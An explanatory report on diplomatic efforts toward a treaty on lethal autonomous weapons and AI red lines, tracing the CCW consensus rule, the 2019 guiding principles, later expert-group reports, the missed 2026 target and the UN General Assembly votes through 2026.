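# Deadlines and partial outcomes in campaigns for autonomous weapons and AI red-line treaties

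## The forums, the campaigns and the kinds of agreement they seek

Two separate appeals for international rules on artificial intelligence (AI) had a 2026 deadline. The UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) asked states to conclude a treaty on autonomous weapons by then, and in September 2025 a group of researchers, former politicians and organisations asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. In early December 2026, neither agreement existed. States had met in Geneva in November and given themselves two more years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Governments had announced nothing of the kind the red-lines campaign wanted.

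An autonomous weapon, which diplomats call a lethal autonomous weapon system, can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* define a red line as a specific prohibition on a use or behaviour of AI that is too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. Their examples of possible red lines include AI authority over nuclear launches and weapons that kill without meaningful human control, so the two subjects overlap.

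The ICRC is a neutral humanitarian organisation that assists people in armed conflicts and works to develop the laws of war. Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of civil society groups that campaigns for new international law to ensure human control over the use of force. The organisers of the Global Call come from The Future Society, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI). The Future Society is a non-profit that works on AI governance, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded CHAI.

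Governments disagree about whether autonomous weapons need new law. International humanitarian law, the rules on how parties may fight a war, already applies to every weapon. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), Russia argued in November that this law already governs autonomous technologies, and the United States preferred voluntary norms. Most of the governments present replied that humanitarian law had not been designed for automated targeting decisions. Much of the dispute over forums and dates follows from this disagreement, because a government that thinks existing law is sufficient has little reason to want a deadline for new law.

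### Geneva: the CCW and its consensus rule

Most of the talks on autonomous weapons have taken place in Geneva under a 1980 treaty, the *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons*. Diplomats call it the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW, and 128 states are parties to it. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, an introduction by the UN's disarmament office, describes a framework convention with protocols attached. The framework convention contains general provisions, such as the rules for joining and for negotiating new protocols, and the protocols contain the prohibitions and restrictions. Each of the five protocols so far covers one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may decline the rest. A treaty on autonomous weapons within this system would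 be a sixth protocol.

By long practice, the CCW adopts a decision only if no party objects. A government that dislikes a protocol could decline to join it, but the consensus rule also lets that government stop the other 127 parties from adopting it, at least inside the CCW.

*Majorities, Not Consensus*, from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, describes consensus in the CCW as more a tradition than an explicit procedural requirement. It acknowledges that unanimity can be a sign that persuasion has taken place, and that states are more likely to comply with norms they have all accepted. But it also finds that opponents of arms control have repeatedly used their de facto veto to protect military interests, and it proposes keeping consensus as the aim, with a majority vote as the fallback. States that benefit from the veto would presumably use it to block this reform. Reaching Critical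 Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, had given up on fixing the process by the time of its *CCW Report Vol 11 No 4* and urged states to move the whole discussion to a more democratic forum. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (2026), from the UN's own disarmament office, UNODA, is more guarded and treats the matter as a balance between progress and the legitimacy that consensus brings.

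Between major decisions, a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) carries on the work. Every party to the convention can attend, as can other states, international organisations and non-governmental groups. Informal meetings of experts took place in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties then set up the GGE, which first met in 2017. The group can discuss, draft and recommend, but it cannot adopt a protocol. Because both the group and the parties work by consensus, an objecting state can block a text in the group or later, when it reaches the parties.

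Those parties decide at annual meetings and at larger Review Conferences, which they hold about every five years. The interval follows a suggestion by the first Review Conference, quoted in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016). The sixth took place in December 2021 and the seventh in November 2026. Annual meetings can also set mandates, so a disappointing Review Conference does not have to stall a subject for five years. The GGE's mandate for 2024 to 2026, for example, came from the 2023 annual meeting.

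### New York: the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has 193 members. Draft resolutions on weapons go first to its disarmament committee, the First Committee, where a majority is enough and no state has a veto. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Such resolutions are not binding, even on the states that vote for them. Three weeks later in Geneva, where one objection can block a decision, broad support of this kind could not produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

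New York has advantages besides voting. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, point out that every state has a mission in New York, while some have none in Geneva. The agenda is also wider. CCW talks concentrate on humanitarian law, but the 96 states at informal consultations in New York in May 2025 could also discuss human rights, the use of autonomous weapons by police and their spread to armed groups. Most states at that meeting still regarded the CCW as the most suitable forum for the time being, probably because the major military powers take part in it and are more likely to join a treaty they helped to write.

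In the UN General Assembly in New York, a majority of states can adopt a treaty as well as make recommendations. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at its negotiating conference, and within days the Assembly adopted the same text by vote. A third route is to negotiate outside the UN, as states did to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Both routes avoid the veto that consensus gives each state, but neither can make an unwilling state join the treaty.

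### Five kinds of agreement

Short of a treaty, governments have several ways of agreeing on something. The table runs from the weakest to the strongest.

| Kind of agreement | What a state commits itself to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Accepting certain statements as common ground for later talks | The guiding principles on autonomous weapons of 2019 |
| Political declaration | Acting in a stated way, as a public promise without legal force | The US-led declaration on military AI of 2023 |
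| General Assembly resolution | No legal duty; its supporters recommend a course to all states and can have the UN hold meetings or write reports | Resolution 79/62 of 2024, the basis for the 2025 consultations in New York |
| Negotiating mandate | A process with a set product, timetable and decision rule, but no restraint on weapons or AI in the meantime | The plan of seven states for talks on a protocol in 2027, which the CCW did not adopt |
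| Binding treaty | Obeying its rules as a matter of international law, once the state has ratified it and it has entered into force | The CCW protocol on blinding laser weapons |

The order reflects how close each kind of agreement is to legal obligation, not how much effect it has. A negotiating mandate is one step below a treaty, yet a state can support one and keep building whatever it likes during the talks. A political declaration ranks lower but may contain promises about conduct that take effect immediately. Resolutions are hard to place because a state gives up less by voting for one than by signing a serious declaration, but a resolution carries the authority of the whole Assembly and can start a formal process.

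Mandates vary widely in what they authorise, so diplomats have good reason to fight over single verbs. The GGE's instructions for 2024 to 2026 were to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", and to do so "without prejudging its nature". The group therefore had to do less than negotiate and produce less than a finished text, and the final phrase left open whether the instrument would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the group, read the wording aloud to delegates in New York and called it "a carefully crafted formula", according to the briefing text in the Permanent Representation of the Netherlands' *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*.

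The seven states' plan was much firmer. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) describes twenty-five days of negotiation over three sessions in 2027 and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting. Because a protocol is binding by definition, adopting that term would have settled the legal form in advance. In November, states instead adopted a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*). This goes further than "elements" but leaves the question of form open.

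Some governments would choose none of the five. The options that the GGE considered in its 2020 round included, according to Digital Watch, a binding instrument, a political declaration and a technical compilation of existing law and good practice, as well as the view that no further legal measures are necessary. According to the chair's summary of that round, the options do not necessarily exclude one another. States could, for instance, issue a declaration first and negotiate a treaty afterwards. It is disputed whether an early declaration helps bring about a treaty or gives reluctant governments an excuse to stop there, and the cases differ.

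### Target dates and mandated end dates

A target date is one that campaigners or officials urge but states have not adopted, such as the Secretary-General's and the ICRC's date for an autonomous weapons treaty. States set a mandated end date by writing it into a negotiating body's instructions. The GGE's mandate, for example, required it to report to the Seventh Review Conference at the end of 2026.

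The two deadlines are easy to confuse because both fell in 2026. States missed the target for a treaty, but the GGE delivered its report on time. According to a United Nations transcript, the GGE's chair told a preparatory committee that the group had adopted the report by consensus on 4 September.

A target date is easy to set because it needs no state's consent. Those who set it can pick an ambitious year, and no government has broken a promise if the date is missed. A mandated end date is usually later and tied to a more modest outcome, because reluctant states help choose both. But it comes with meeting days, a chair and a point when governments have to decide on something.

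A deadline does not guarantee that states will agree. The GGE also had to report to the previous Review Conference, in December 2021, and failed to reach consensus on conclusions or recommendations. The current drafting mandate expires in 2028, but CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) could be read to mean that rules will begin to apply that year. States will decide on the legal form only after the drafting is over, and if they choose a protocol, they would still have to ratify it.

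The date in the Global Call is a target its signatories chose. No group of states had set it as the end date of a negotiation.

### Five questions for a partial outcome

In this report, a partial outcome is anything states agree to short of a binding treaty. Campaigners tend to call such outcomes failures, while the diplomats who chaired the meeting tend to call them progress. Asking five questions about an outcome is more informative than either label.

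1. Does it commit the states that have the technology? For autonomous weapons these are above all the large military powers, and for advanced AI the few countries where the leading developers work, chiefly the United States and China. An agreement without them may still put political pressure on them, but that is a slower and less certain effect.

2. Does it settle any content? Shared wording can hide a disagreement. In 2025, as Bruun and colleagues describe, most states in the GGE endorsed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment". Austria and Pakistan held that existing law already requires such control, while the United States regarded it as useful guidance on how to comply with the law and denied that it was a legal requirement. The phrase had wide support, and the legal question behind it remained open.

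3. Does it fix the form, date and decision rule of the next step? The November 2026 mandate has an end date and a decision rule, consensus, but no legal form. An outcome with none of the three leaves campaigners to argue for a new process from the beginning.

4. Can anyone check compliance? The organisers of the Global Call want red lines that are verifiable and have robust enforcement mechanisms behind them. This is a demanding standard for software. The same drone may need a human pilot or not depending on the program it runs, so an inspector who counts drones learns little about their autonomy.

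5. Does it last when governments change? A new government can abandon a political declaration by announcing that it no longer agrees, or just by ignoring it. Leaving a treaty takes longer. A party to the CCW has to give a year's notice, and if it is at war when the year ends, it stays bound until the fighting is over.

Good answers to all five questions are rare, partly because a good answer to the first makes a good answer to the second harder to achieve. When the military powers take part and each has a veto, they can demand weaker rules in exchange for their consent. Willing states that go ahead without them can write stricter rules, but must hope that the powers will join later or at least follow the rules without joining. An AI red-lines campaign faces the same choice, but private companies build most of the systems it wants to restrain, so governments would first have to bind those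 companies under domestic law.

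## The eleven guiding principles of 2019

In November 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States all attended the meeting, and any one of them could have blocked the decision. The principles therefore have the support of the main military powers, support that later treaty proposals have lacked. But they have very little substance, and diplomats have since disagreed about whether they helped or hindered the case for new law.

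### From ten possible principles to eleven

The GGE wrote most of the list in 2018, when it met for ten days under the Indian diplomat Amandeep Singh Gill. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) contains ten "possible guiding principles". Austria, Brazil and Chile proposed going further, with a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument, and other governments preferred a political declaration. According to ICT4Peace (2018), a foundation that took part in the talks, the group rejected both options and kept its existing mandate after running eight hours over time, until 1:10 on a Saturday morning.

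The group had only seven official days in 2019, and its new chair, Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of North Macedonia, added three informal ones. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's section of the SIPRI yearbook, describes two changes to the list. The group dropped the word "possible" and added a principle on human-machine interaction, which became principle (c). At the insistence of the United States, it also removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report, although earlier reports had used it. Brazil and Costa Rica were among the countries that criticized that decision. *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control over weapons* (Acheson, 2019) records that the final meeting lasted until 03:08.

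The CCW's annual meeting took up the list on 13–15 November. According to the United Nations' *Informe final* (2019), the Spanish version of the meeting's official report, the parties endorsed the principles and attached them as an annex, but only took note of the GGE's other conclusions. They also told the group that it could develop the principles further and asked it for recommendations in time for the Sixth Review Conference in 2021.

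The parties argued at length about future meetings. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin report that almost all states wanted thirty days of talks over the next two years, and only Russia, citing the CCW's poor finances, insisted on twenty. The parties compromised on ten days in 2020 and ten to twenty in 2021. Russia also resisted a mandate for the "development" of rules, as opposed to their consideration and clarification, but the word stayed in. The parties could not agree on a formal process to create a legal instrument, according to the Arms Control Association's *Decision on Autonomous Weapons Talks Eludes CCW* (2019).

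### What the principles say

In an introductory sentence, the group affirmed that international law and "relevant ethical perspectives" should guide its work, and noted that these weapons may pose challenges to humanitarian law. It affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so governments could accept them without conceding anything about the eventual outcome.

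| Subject | Principles | Content | Addition to existing law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | (a), (e) | Humanitarian law covers these weapons; states must check whether a new weapon would be illegal | None |
| The human role | (b), (c), (d), (i) | People remain responsible, within a human chain of command; their interaction with the machine should keep its use lawful; policymakers should not describe machines as if they were human | (c) links human involvement to lawful use, without saying how much is necessary |
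| Safeguards | (f), (g) | States should consider hacking, terrorist acquisition and proliferation, and assess risks during development | (g) could cover harms that a legal review would miss |
| Benefits of the technology | (h), (j) | States should consider whether the technology can help them obey the law, and should not hamper its peaceful uses | No legal duty; both favour caution about regulation |
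| Forum | (k) | The CCW is an appropriate framework for the subject | None |

Principle (a) holds that humanitarian law "continues to apply fully to all weapons systems". A commander who uses an autonomous weapon must still distinguish civilians from combatants and avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-profit that promotes public scrutiny of weapons, points out in *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) that no state had argued otherwise in the talks. The GGE had already agreed on the point in its 2017 report. Moyes's more serious objection is that the principle leaves out human rights law, which matters when, for example, the police use a weapon outside an armed conflict.

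In 2019 states agreed that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagreed about whether it is sufficient, a question principle (a) does not address.

Under principle (b), humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Principle (d) adds that forces should operate the weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control. Together they rule out blaming the software for an attack, but they hardly cover what the person who answers for it must do beforehand. If a commander releases a drone to search a large area for many hours and it destroys a bus, the commander is accountable, but neither principle indicates how small the area or how short the search should have been. Article 36 also points out that an army could authorise a system with so much freedom of action that its commander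 is formally accountable for an outcome without being reasonably responsible for it.

Principle (c), the late addition, comes closest to the question of control. It says that human-machine interaction "should ensure" that the use of these weapons complies with international law, and that its "quality and extent" should depend on factors such as the operational context and what the weapon can do. This does more than restate existing law, because it makes human involvement a means of compliance and allows the amount to vary with the situation. The ICRC (2019) welcomed the addition. Article 36 called it useful, but only as a placeholder for more substantial work. A more substantial principle was hardly possible in 2019, when most states spoke of "human control" and the United States insisted that "human judgement" was the more meaningful term.

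Under principle (e), a state that develops or acquires a new weapon must review whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The obligation comes from Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. The principle applies it only "in accordance with States' obligations", so the principle creates no new duty for states outside that protocol. The United States has never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Austria objected in the 2019 talks that each government conducts its reviews at its own discretion and that the reviews therefore do nothing to develop international standards. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of scientists, warned that functions that depend on machine learning can be hard to review.

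Under principle (j), neither talks nor policy measures should hamper "progress in or access to peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies". The concern arises because weapons and civilian products use the same sensors and algorithms. Article 36 thought it implausible that states would ban sensors or computers by accident, and noted that the CCW's prohibition of blinding lasers had not affected civilian technology. It took the worry about access more seriously, since governments might restrict exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. But that risk depends on how negotiators draft a treaty and is not a reason to avoid one. It is also odd that the principle covers "discussions", since talks alone cannot hold up civilian research.

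### What the principles leave out

No principle prohibits a weapon or a way of using one. Principle (e) comes closest, since it requires a state to assess whether other law prohibits its weapon. According to Digital Watch's summary, the conclusions of the GGE's 2019 report go a little further and rule out using a system that cannot comply with humanitarian law. This restates existing law, and it was among the conclusions that the parties noted but did not endorse.

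There is also no agreed definition of autonomous weapons. According to the United Nations report of 2018, some delegations considered a working definition essential, while others thought the lack of one should not hold up progress. States had generally agreed to focus on autonomy in selecting and engaging targets, but at a late-night session in August 2019 the Russian delegation repeatedly denied that autonomy was a key characteristic of these weapons. Russia had earlier wanted the group to discuss only future systems with advanced AI, not existing ones. Without a definition, a government can endorse all eleven principles and still claim that they apply to none of its weapons.

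The list also contains no duty to report on national practice and no way to verify that practice. Its verbs are mostly soft. "Must" appears in only three principles, on responsibility, accountability and weapons reviews, and two of those refer expressly to existing international law. Principles with newer content, such as (c), use "should".

France and Germany nonetheless presented the same eleven principles as a political declaration of the Alliance for Multilateralism, a diplomatic grouping outside the CCW. Article 36 suspected that this let the two governments say they had delivered the declaration they had promised.

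### The 2020 commentaries and the 2021 Review Conference

The next chair, Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia, asked governments to explain how they would put the principles into practice nationally. This gave the GGE work to do during the pandemic, which forced it to cancel its June 2020 meeting and postpone its November one. States and civil society groups had until 1 August to submit commentaries, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*.

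The states' replies covered more than the principles did. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons*, an analysis of thirty state commentaries, found several that mentioned limits on how long and over what area a system may operate. Some states suggested restricting the types of target, and several thought that users must understand how a weapon will function in practice. Many of these ideas had come up in the 2019 talks, but governments now had to put their positions in writing. Human Rights Watch (2020) estimated that at least three-quarters of states treated "human control" as central, a phrase the United States had kept out of the expert group's report a year earlier.

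Kārkliņš could not turn these overlaps into an agreed text. The chair's summary of the 2020 session, published in April 2021, listed possible elements for consensus. One was that states shall ensure that a human operator or commander exercises judgement over the operational context, including through constraints on the weapon. This would have strengthened the "should" in principle (c) to "shall" and made the principle more specific. But the summary did not commit the states, and the GGE again failed to agree on conclusions in three further sessions in 2021.

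The Sixth Review Conference, on 13–17 December 2021, therefore started from very little. *The world just blew a 'historic opportunity' to stop killer robots* (Kahn, 2021) reports that many countries wanted a ban, but the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, India and Israel were among those that opposed any legally binding restrictions. The conference gave the GGE ten days in 2022 to "consider proposals and elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". The group could take into account "the example of existing protocols", which left open the idea of a treaty, and unspecified "other options". The US representative called this "a dream mandate" for all countries because it ruled nothing out. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist and spokesperson for Stop Killer Robots, called the meeting "a complete failure, a disaster really".

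The conference left every option open, which amounted to a refusal for states that had spent eight years asking for a negotiation. Verity Coyle of Amnesty International concluded that the sixty or so governments in favour of a ban should start a parallel process in a forum without the consensus rule.

### What the 2022 and 2023 reports added

The GGE's next report, the United Nations' *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022), has just four paragraphs of conclusions, and the group spent four days of its July session on the draft. The 2019 principles emphasise human responsibility, and the 2022 report adds that a state is internationally responsible for all its wrongful acts, including those involving autonomous weapons. It also specifies that the humans who plan and conduct attacks must comply with humanitarian law. Both points usefully clarify obligations that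 already bound governments.

The 2018 report listed four categories of options, from a binding instrument to no further legal measures. By 2022 there was a fifth, an approach that "prohibits and regulates on the basis of IHL" (international humanitarian law). Governments were still far apart in their working papers for the 2022 session. Eleven states, including Argentina, the Philippines and Nigeria, submitted a draft Protocol VI, while the United States and five allies submitted a paper on "Principles and Good Practices".

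The group's 2023 report, four years later, went further than the eleven principles. Under the report, as Digital Watch summarises it, states should limit the types of target that these systems can engage and the duration and scope of their operations. They must also train operators adequately, and they must not deploy a system that cannot comply with international law. This last requirement repeats a rule the group had stated in 2019. But none of the eleven principles is as practical for a commander as the limits on targets, duration and scope, which a military can build into a weapon or its orders.

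### Did the principles help or hinder a treaty?

On a favourable reading, the principles gave negotiators an agreed minimum, so later texts could start from human responsibility and the application of humanitarian law without reopening the debate on either. Gjorgjinski used them this way. According to the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019), which contains the chair's summary, he arranged a draft of that year's conclusions as sub-points under each principle. The mandate for 2020 and 2021 directed the group to consider the principles, the 2020 commentaries were about them, and the GGE was still discussing them in 2021.

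After that, the guiding principles appear less often. Neither the December 2021 mandate, as reproduced in the 2022 United Nations report, nor the report's own conclusions mention them by name. Both repeat the introductory sentence about international law and ethical perspectives, but omit the part most useful to anyone who wanted new law, the acknowledgement that the technology may pose challenges to humanitarian law.

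Much of the minimum standard in the principles also predated them. By 2017 the GGE had agreed that humanitarian law applies, that states must ensure accountability for lethal action and that its work should not hamper civilian research. The best argument for the principles is principle (c), added in 2019. It gave states a reason to specify what human involvement requires, and that question continues through the commentaries and the 2023 limits to later drafts of an instrument. States might have arrived at similar limits and drafts without principle (c), since the dispute about control had begun years before.

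On an unfavourable reading, the principles helped opponents of a treaty argue that existing law suffices. The 2018 report, which contains the first ten principles, supports this reading. It also records the view that no further legal measures are needed because humanitarian law is "fully applicable", which repeats principle (a) almost word for word. But that premise does not establish the conclusion, and the chairs' later summaries show attempts to close the gap. In 2019 the argument was that the law is fully applicable "and sufficient", and in the summary of the 2020 session it was "fully applicable and sufficiently clear". The dispute is entirely about these added claims, which no principle supports.

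Opponents could reach this position without the principles. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin list Australia, Israel, Russia and the United States as seeing no need for further legal measures in 2019. Their example is a Russian working paper from April 2018, several months before the GGE adopted its first list of principles.

The US use of principle (h) is a clearer case of a government using the principles against regulation. In a statement to the GGE in September 2020, *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020), the US delegation asserted that this principle "recognizes" that the technology can be used to uphold compliance with humanitarian law. Under the principle, states need only give "consideration" to such use. The delegation thus presented a question for discussion as an agreed finding, and argued that taking advantage of the technology's opportunities can be as important as minimising its risks. It also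 opposed any decision on the form of an outcome before the group had worked through the substance.

The chair's summary of the 2020 session contained a similar expansion of principle (j), which protects "peaceful uses". The summary's possible elements included a duty not to hamper "civilian and military research and development". If states had agreed to this duty, a safeguard for civilian industry would also have protected weapons programmes.

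Campaigners also quoted the list for their own purposes. In June 2019 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2019), as the coalition then called itself, argued that if the CCW was the appropriate framework, as its members kept affirming, the only path forward was to negotiate a new protocol there. Principle (k) does not go that far either. Texts this general are easy to quote in support of almost anything, but governments that opposed a treaty had an advantage because the consensus rule let them block one without winning the argument.

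The campaign's other complaint was about time. In the same statement, it asked what it could mean to "operationalize" guiding principles, and governments then spent much of 2020 trying to answer. This probably set back the treaty's supporters less than they feared. The pandemic had disrupted the meetings anyway, and the states that refused a negotiating mandate in 2021 would have been very unlikely to grant one a year earlier.

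## The 2026 target for an autonomous weapons treaty

The eleven principles and the reports that followed them included no date for new law. In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed one in *A New Agenda for Peace*, a policy brief on conflict and disarmament, recommending that states "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons. That October, he and Mirjana Spoljaric, the president of the ICRC, jointly appealed for a treaty by the same year. Campaigners soon called 2026 a deadline, although no group of governments ever accepted it.

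### What the appeals asked for

Guterres wanted a treaty that would prohibit autonomous weapons that "function without human control or oversight" and cannot be used lawfully under humanitarian law. The treaty would regulate all other autonomous weapons. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach.

Read literally, the "and" in the prohibition limits the ban to weapons that both lack human control and cannot comply with humanitarian law. Using a weapon that cannot comply is already illegal, so on this reading the ban would add little, and most of the new restrictions would come from the regulations. Just above the recommendation, Guterres argued for a broader ban. He called machines that can take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable" and wanted international law to prohibit them, with no further condition.

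In the same part of the brief, he recommended new norms for military AI and treaty talks on weapons in outer space, but set no year for either. He did not explain why he chose 2026 for autonomous weapons. The next CCW Review Conference was due that year, and it was also the last year of his term, so either may have influenced his choice.

The ICRC's *Joint call by the United Nations Secretary-General*, dated 5 October 2023, asked world leaders to "launch negotiations of a new legally binding instrument" and then "conclude such negotiations by 2026". It did not specify a forum.

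In their appeal, Guterres and Spoljaric called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can predict, such as those controlled by machine learning, which they described as "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself". Depending on what "controlled" means, the ban could cover any weapon that uses machine learning to choose its targets, a far larger class than weapons that cannot be used lawfully. For other autonomous weapons, they proposed limits on where, when and for how long they could be used, on the types of target and on the scale of force. People would also have to be able to supervise these weapons, intervene and switch them off. Several of these limits were close to what the GGE had endorsed a few months earlier, so the ban was the more ambitious proposal.

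Neither text makes clear whether "by 2026" means before the year begins or before it ends, a one-year difference in a timetable of about three years. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) left the year out of the title of *United Nations Secretary-General and the President of the International Committee* (2023), which refers to states launching negotiations "as soon as possible".

### Which governments took up the date

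The parties to the CCW met six weeks after the joint appeal, on 15–17 November 2023. According to the United Nations' *Final report* (2023), they could not agree to confirm their rules of procedure. They did agree on the GGE's mandate for 2024 to 2026, which left open the legal form of any instrument. The group would meet for ten days a year and was to finish its work "as soon as possible, preferably before the end of 2025", although its report was not due until the Seventh Review Conference.

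Guterres wanted a finished treaty in 2026, but the CCW parties had asked for a report that year on what an instrument might contain. If the report arrived only at the Review Conference in November, about six weeks of the year would remain to negotiate a treaty.

The parties to the CCW could have concluded a protocol in 2026 only if the GGE had finished early and their annual meeting in November 2025 had authorised negotiations, but neither happened. *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (Varella, 2025) describes a meeting that was cut from three days to one and lasted 31 minutes. Delegates skipped the general debate and took administrative decisions, such as fixing the dates of the Review Conference. After that, a treaty in 2026 would have needed another forum and a very fast negotiation.

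Writing about the 2023 mandate, the campaign group Reaching Critical Will said that anything short of authority to negotiate a binding instrument was "not a meaningful advancement of work". When Guterres repeated his 2026 target in a report to the General Assembly in August 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) argued that states would have to open negotiations in a new forum to meet it.

The Pact for the Future, which world leaders adopted at a UN summit in September 2024, was another chance to endorse the 2026 date. The first draft, the United Nations' *Pact for the Future* (2024), dates from January and repeats Guterres's recommendation almost word for word, except that states would conclude the treaty "without delay" instead of "by 2026". The final text left out the commitment to conclude a treaty as well. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Pact for the Future directs states to advance discussions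 on killer robots* (2024), Russia, India, the United Kingdom and the United States pushed back during five revisions, and the final text only directs states to "advance with urgency discussions".

The Pact omitted the 2026 date largely because negotiators wanted a text that every government could accept. But the General Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons needed only a majority, and their sponsors, led by Austria, left the date out as well. The Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), resolution 79/62, noted the Secretary-General's calls to "urgently conclude negotiations" but did not mention 2026. It did include the CCW's own preferred deadline for the GGE to finish, the end of 2025.

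A year later, UN General Assembly resolution 80/57, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), described the same appeals as calls "to commence negotiations". It also noted Guterres's remark that the work in the CCW was moving in the right direction. The sponsors had enough votes to adopt the target but chose not to, probably because they wanted as much support as possible and did not want to compete with the CCW talks in Geneva.

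### The votes in the First Committee

The First Committee held its first vote on autonomous weapons on 1 November 2023, less than four weeks after the joint appeal. In the debate, Egypt argued that an algorithm must not be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people (United Nations, *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, 2023). The committee has voted on the subject every autumn since. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and Stop Killer Robots (2025) cover the next two votes, and Løvold covers the most recent.

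| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | US vote | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | That the international community urgently address the risks, and that the Secretary-General report on states' views |
| 5 November 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | That the GGE fulfil its mandate, "preferably by the end of 2025"; two days of consultations in New York |
| 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | That CCW parties "work towards completing the set of elements", "with a view to future negotiations" |
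| 29 October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against | That the CCW "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems" |

The small changes in the vote totals mean little. The 2025 resolution won 156 votes in the committee and 164 in the full Assembly less than four weeks later, probably because more delegations were in the room. More significantly, support held up as the requests became firmer, from calling for attention to the risks in 2023 to calling for negotiations in 2026. But "an instrument" can be non-binding, so a government could vote for the 2026 resolution without supporting a treaty.

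The five votes against in 2026 came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. Russia had opposed the resolution from the start. The United States voted for it in 2024 but against it in 2025, when Israel also moved from abstaining to voting against. Bruun and colleagues write that the shift was probably due to a mix of the change of US administration, greater geopolitical tension and national objections to the wording.

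The wording is probably the least important of these. In some ways the 2025 resolution was milder than the one the United States had supported. It scheduled no new meeting, and it no longer listed international criminal law among the bodies of law that apply to these weapons. But it added the phrase "with a view to future negotiations", which a government opposed to a treaty had reason to dislike.

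But the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States also opposed a separate resolution that autumn on military AI in general. According to a United Nations transcript, the resolution's Dutch sponsor told the committee that its main new element was three days of informal exchanges. Since the United States opposed even this modest step, it was probably objecting to any UN involvement in the subject.

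The US position on the treaty itself had hardly changed. The United States was among the countries that weakened the Pact for the Future, weeks before it voted for the 2024 resolution. In May 2025 a Pentagon spokesperson, quoted in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, said, "We have not been convinced that existing law is insufficient." The earlier US votes in favour had signalled goodwill towards the talks. Losing them was a political setback for the treaty's supporters, but the United States could have blocked a protocol in Geneva however it voted on the resolutions.

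### The New York consultations and the states ready to negotiate

The 2024 resolution led to consultations in New York on 12–13 May 2025, the first Assembly-mandated meeting on autonomous weapons at UN headquarters. Guterres and Spoljaric opened the meeting by calling for a binding instrument, and Guterres warned, according to the United Nations, that "time is running out to take preventative action". The GGE's chair briefed delegates on the work in Geneva, and delegates then heard from experts on legal, humanitarian, security, technical and ethical questions and discussed each briefing with them.

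The consultations could not make decisions. The Assembly had instructed that they be held "in full complementarity" with the GGE and, if possible, after one of its meetings. The consultations produced no concrete next step, and the 2025 resolution only encouraged states to hold "further exchanges". Bruun and colleagues infer that governments were waiting for the GGE to finish in 2026. In their view, the group's three-year mandate allowed deeper discussions in Geneva but made states cautious elsewhere.

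On 5 September 2025, the last day of a GGE session in Geneva, Brazil delivered a statement for 42 CCW parties. The states were prepared to "move ahead towards negotiations within the CCW", according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025). They would start from the rolling text, the chair's draft of elements for an instrument. Two observers, Kiribati and Thailand, also endorsed the statement.

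The list that Varella reproduces is politically broad. It includes France and Germany, which had promoted a political declaration in 2019, as well as Pakistan, Mexico, Nigeria, Kazakhstan and New Zealand, but not the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel or the United Kingdom. The statement left open whether the instrument should be legally binding, which must have made it easier for some of the 42 to join.

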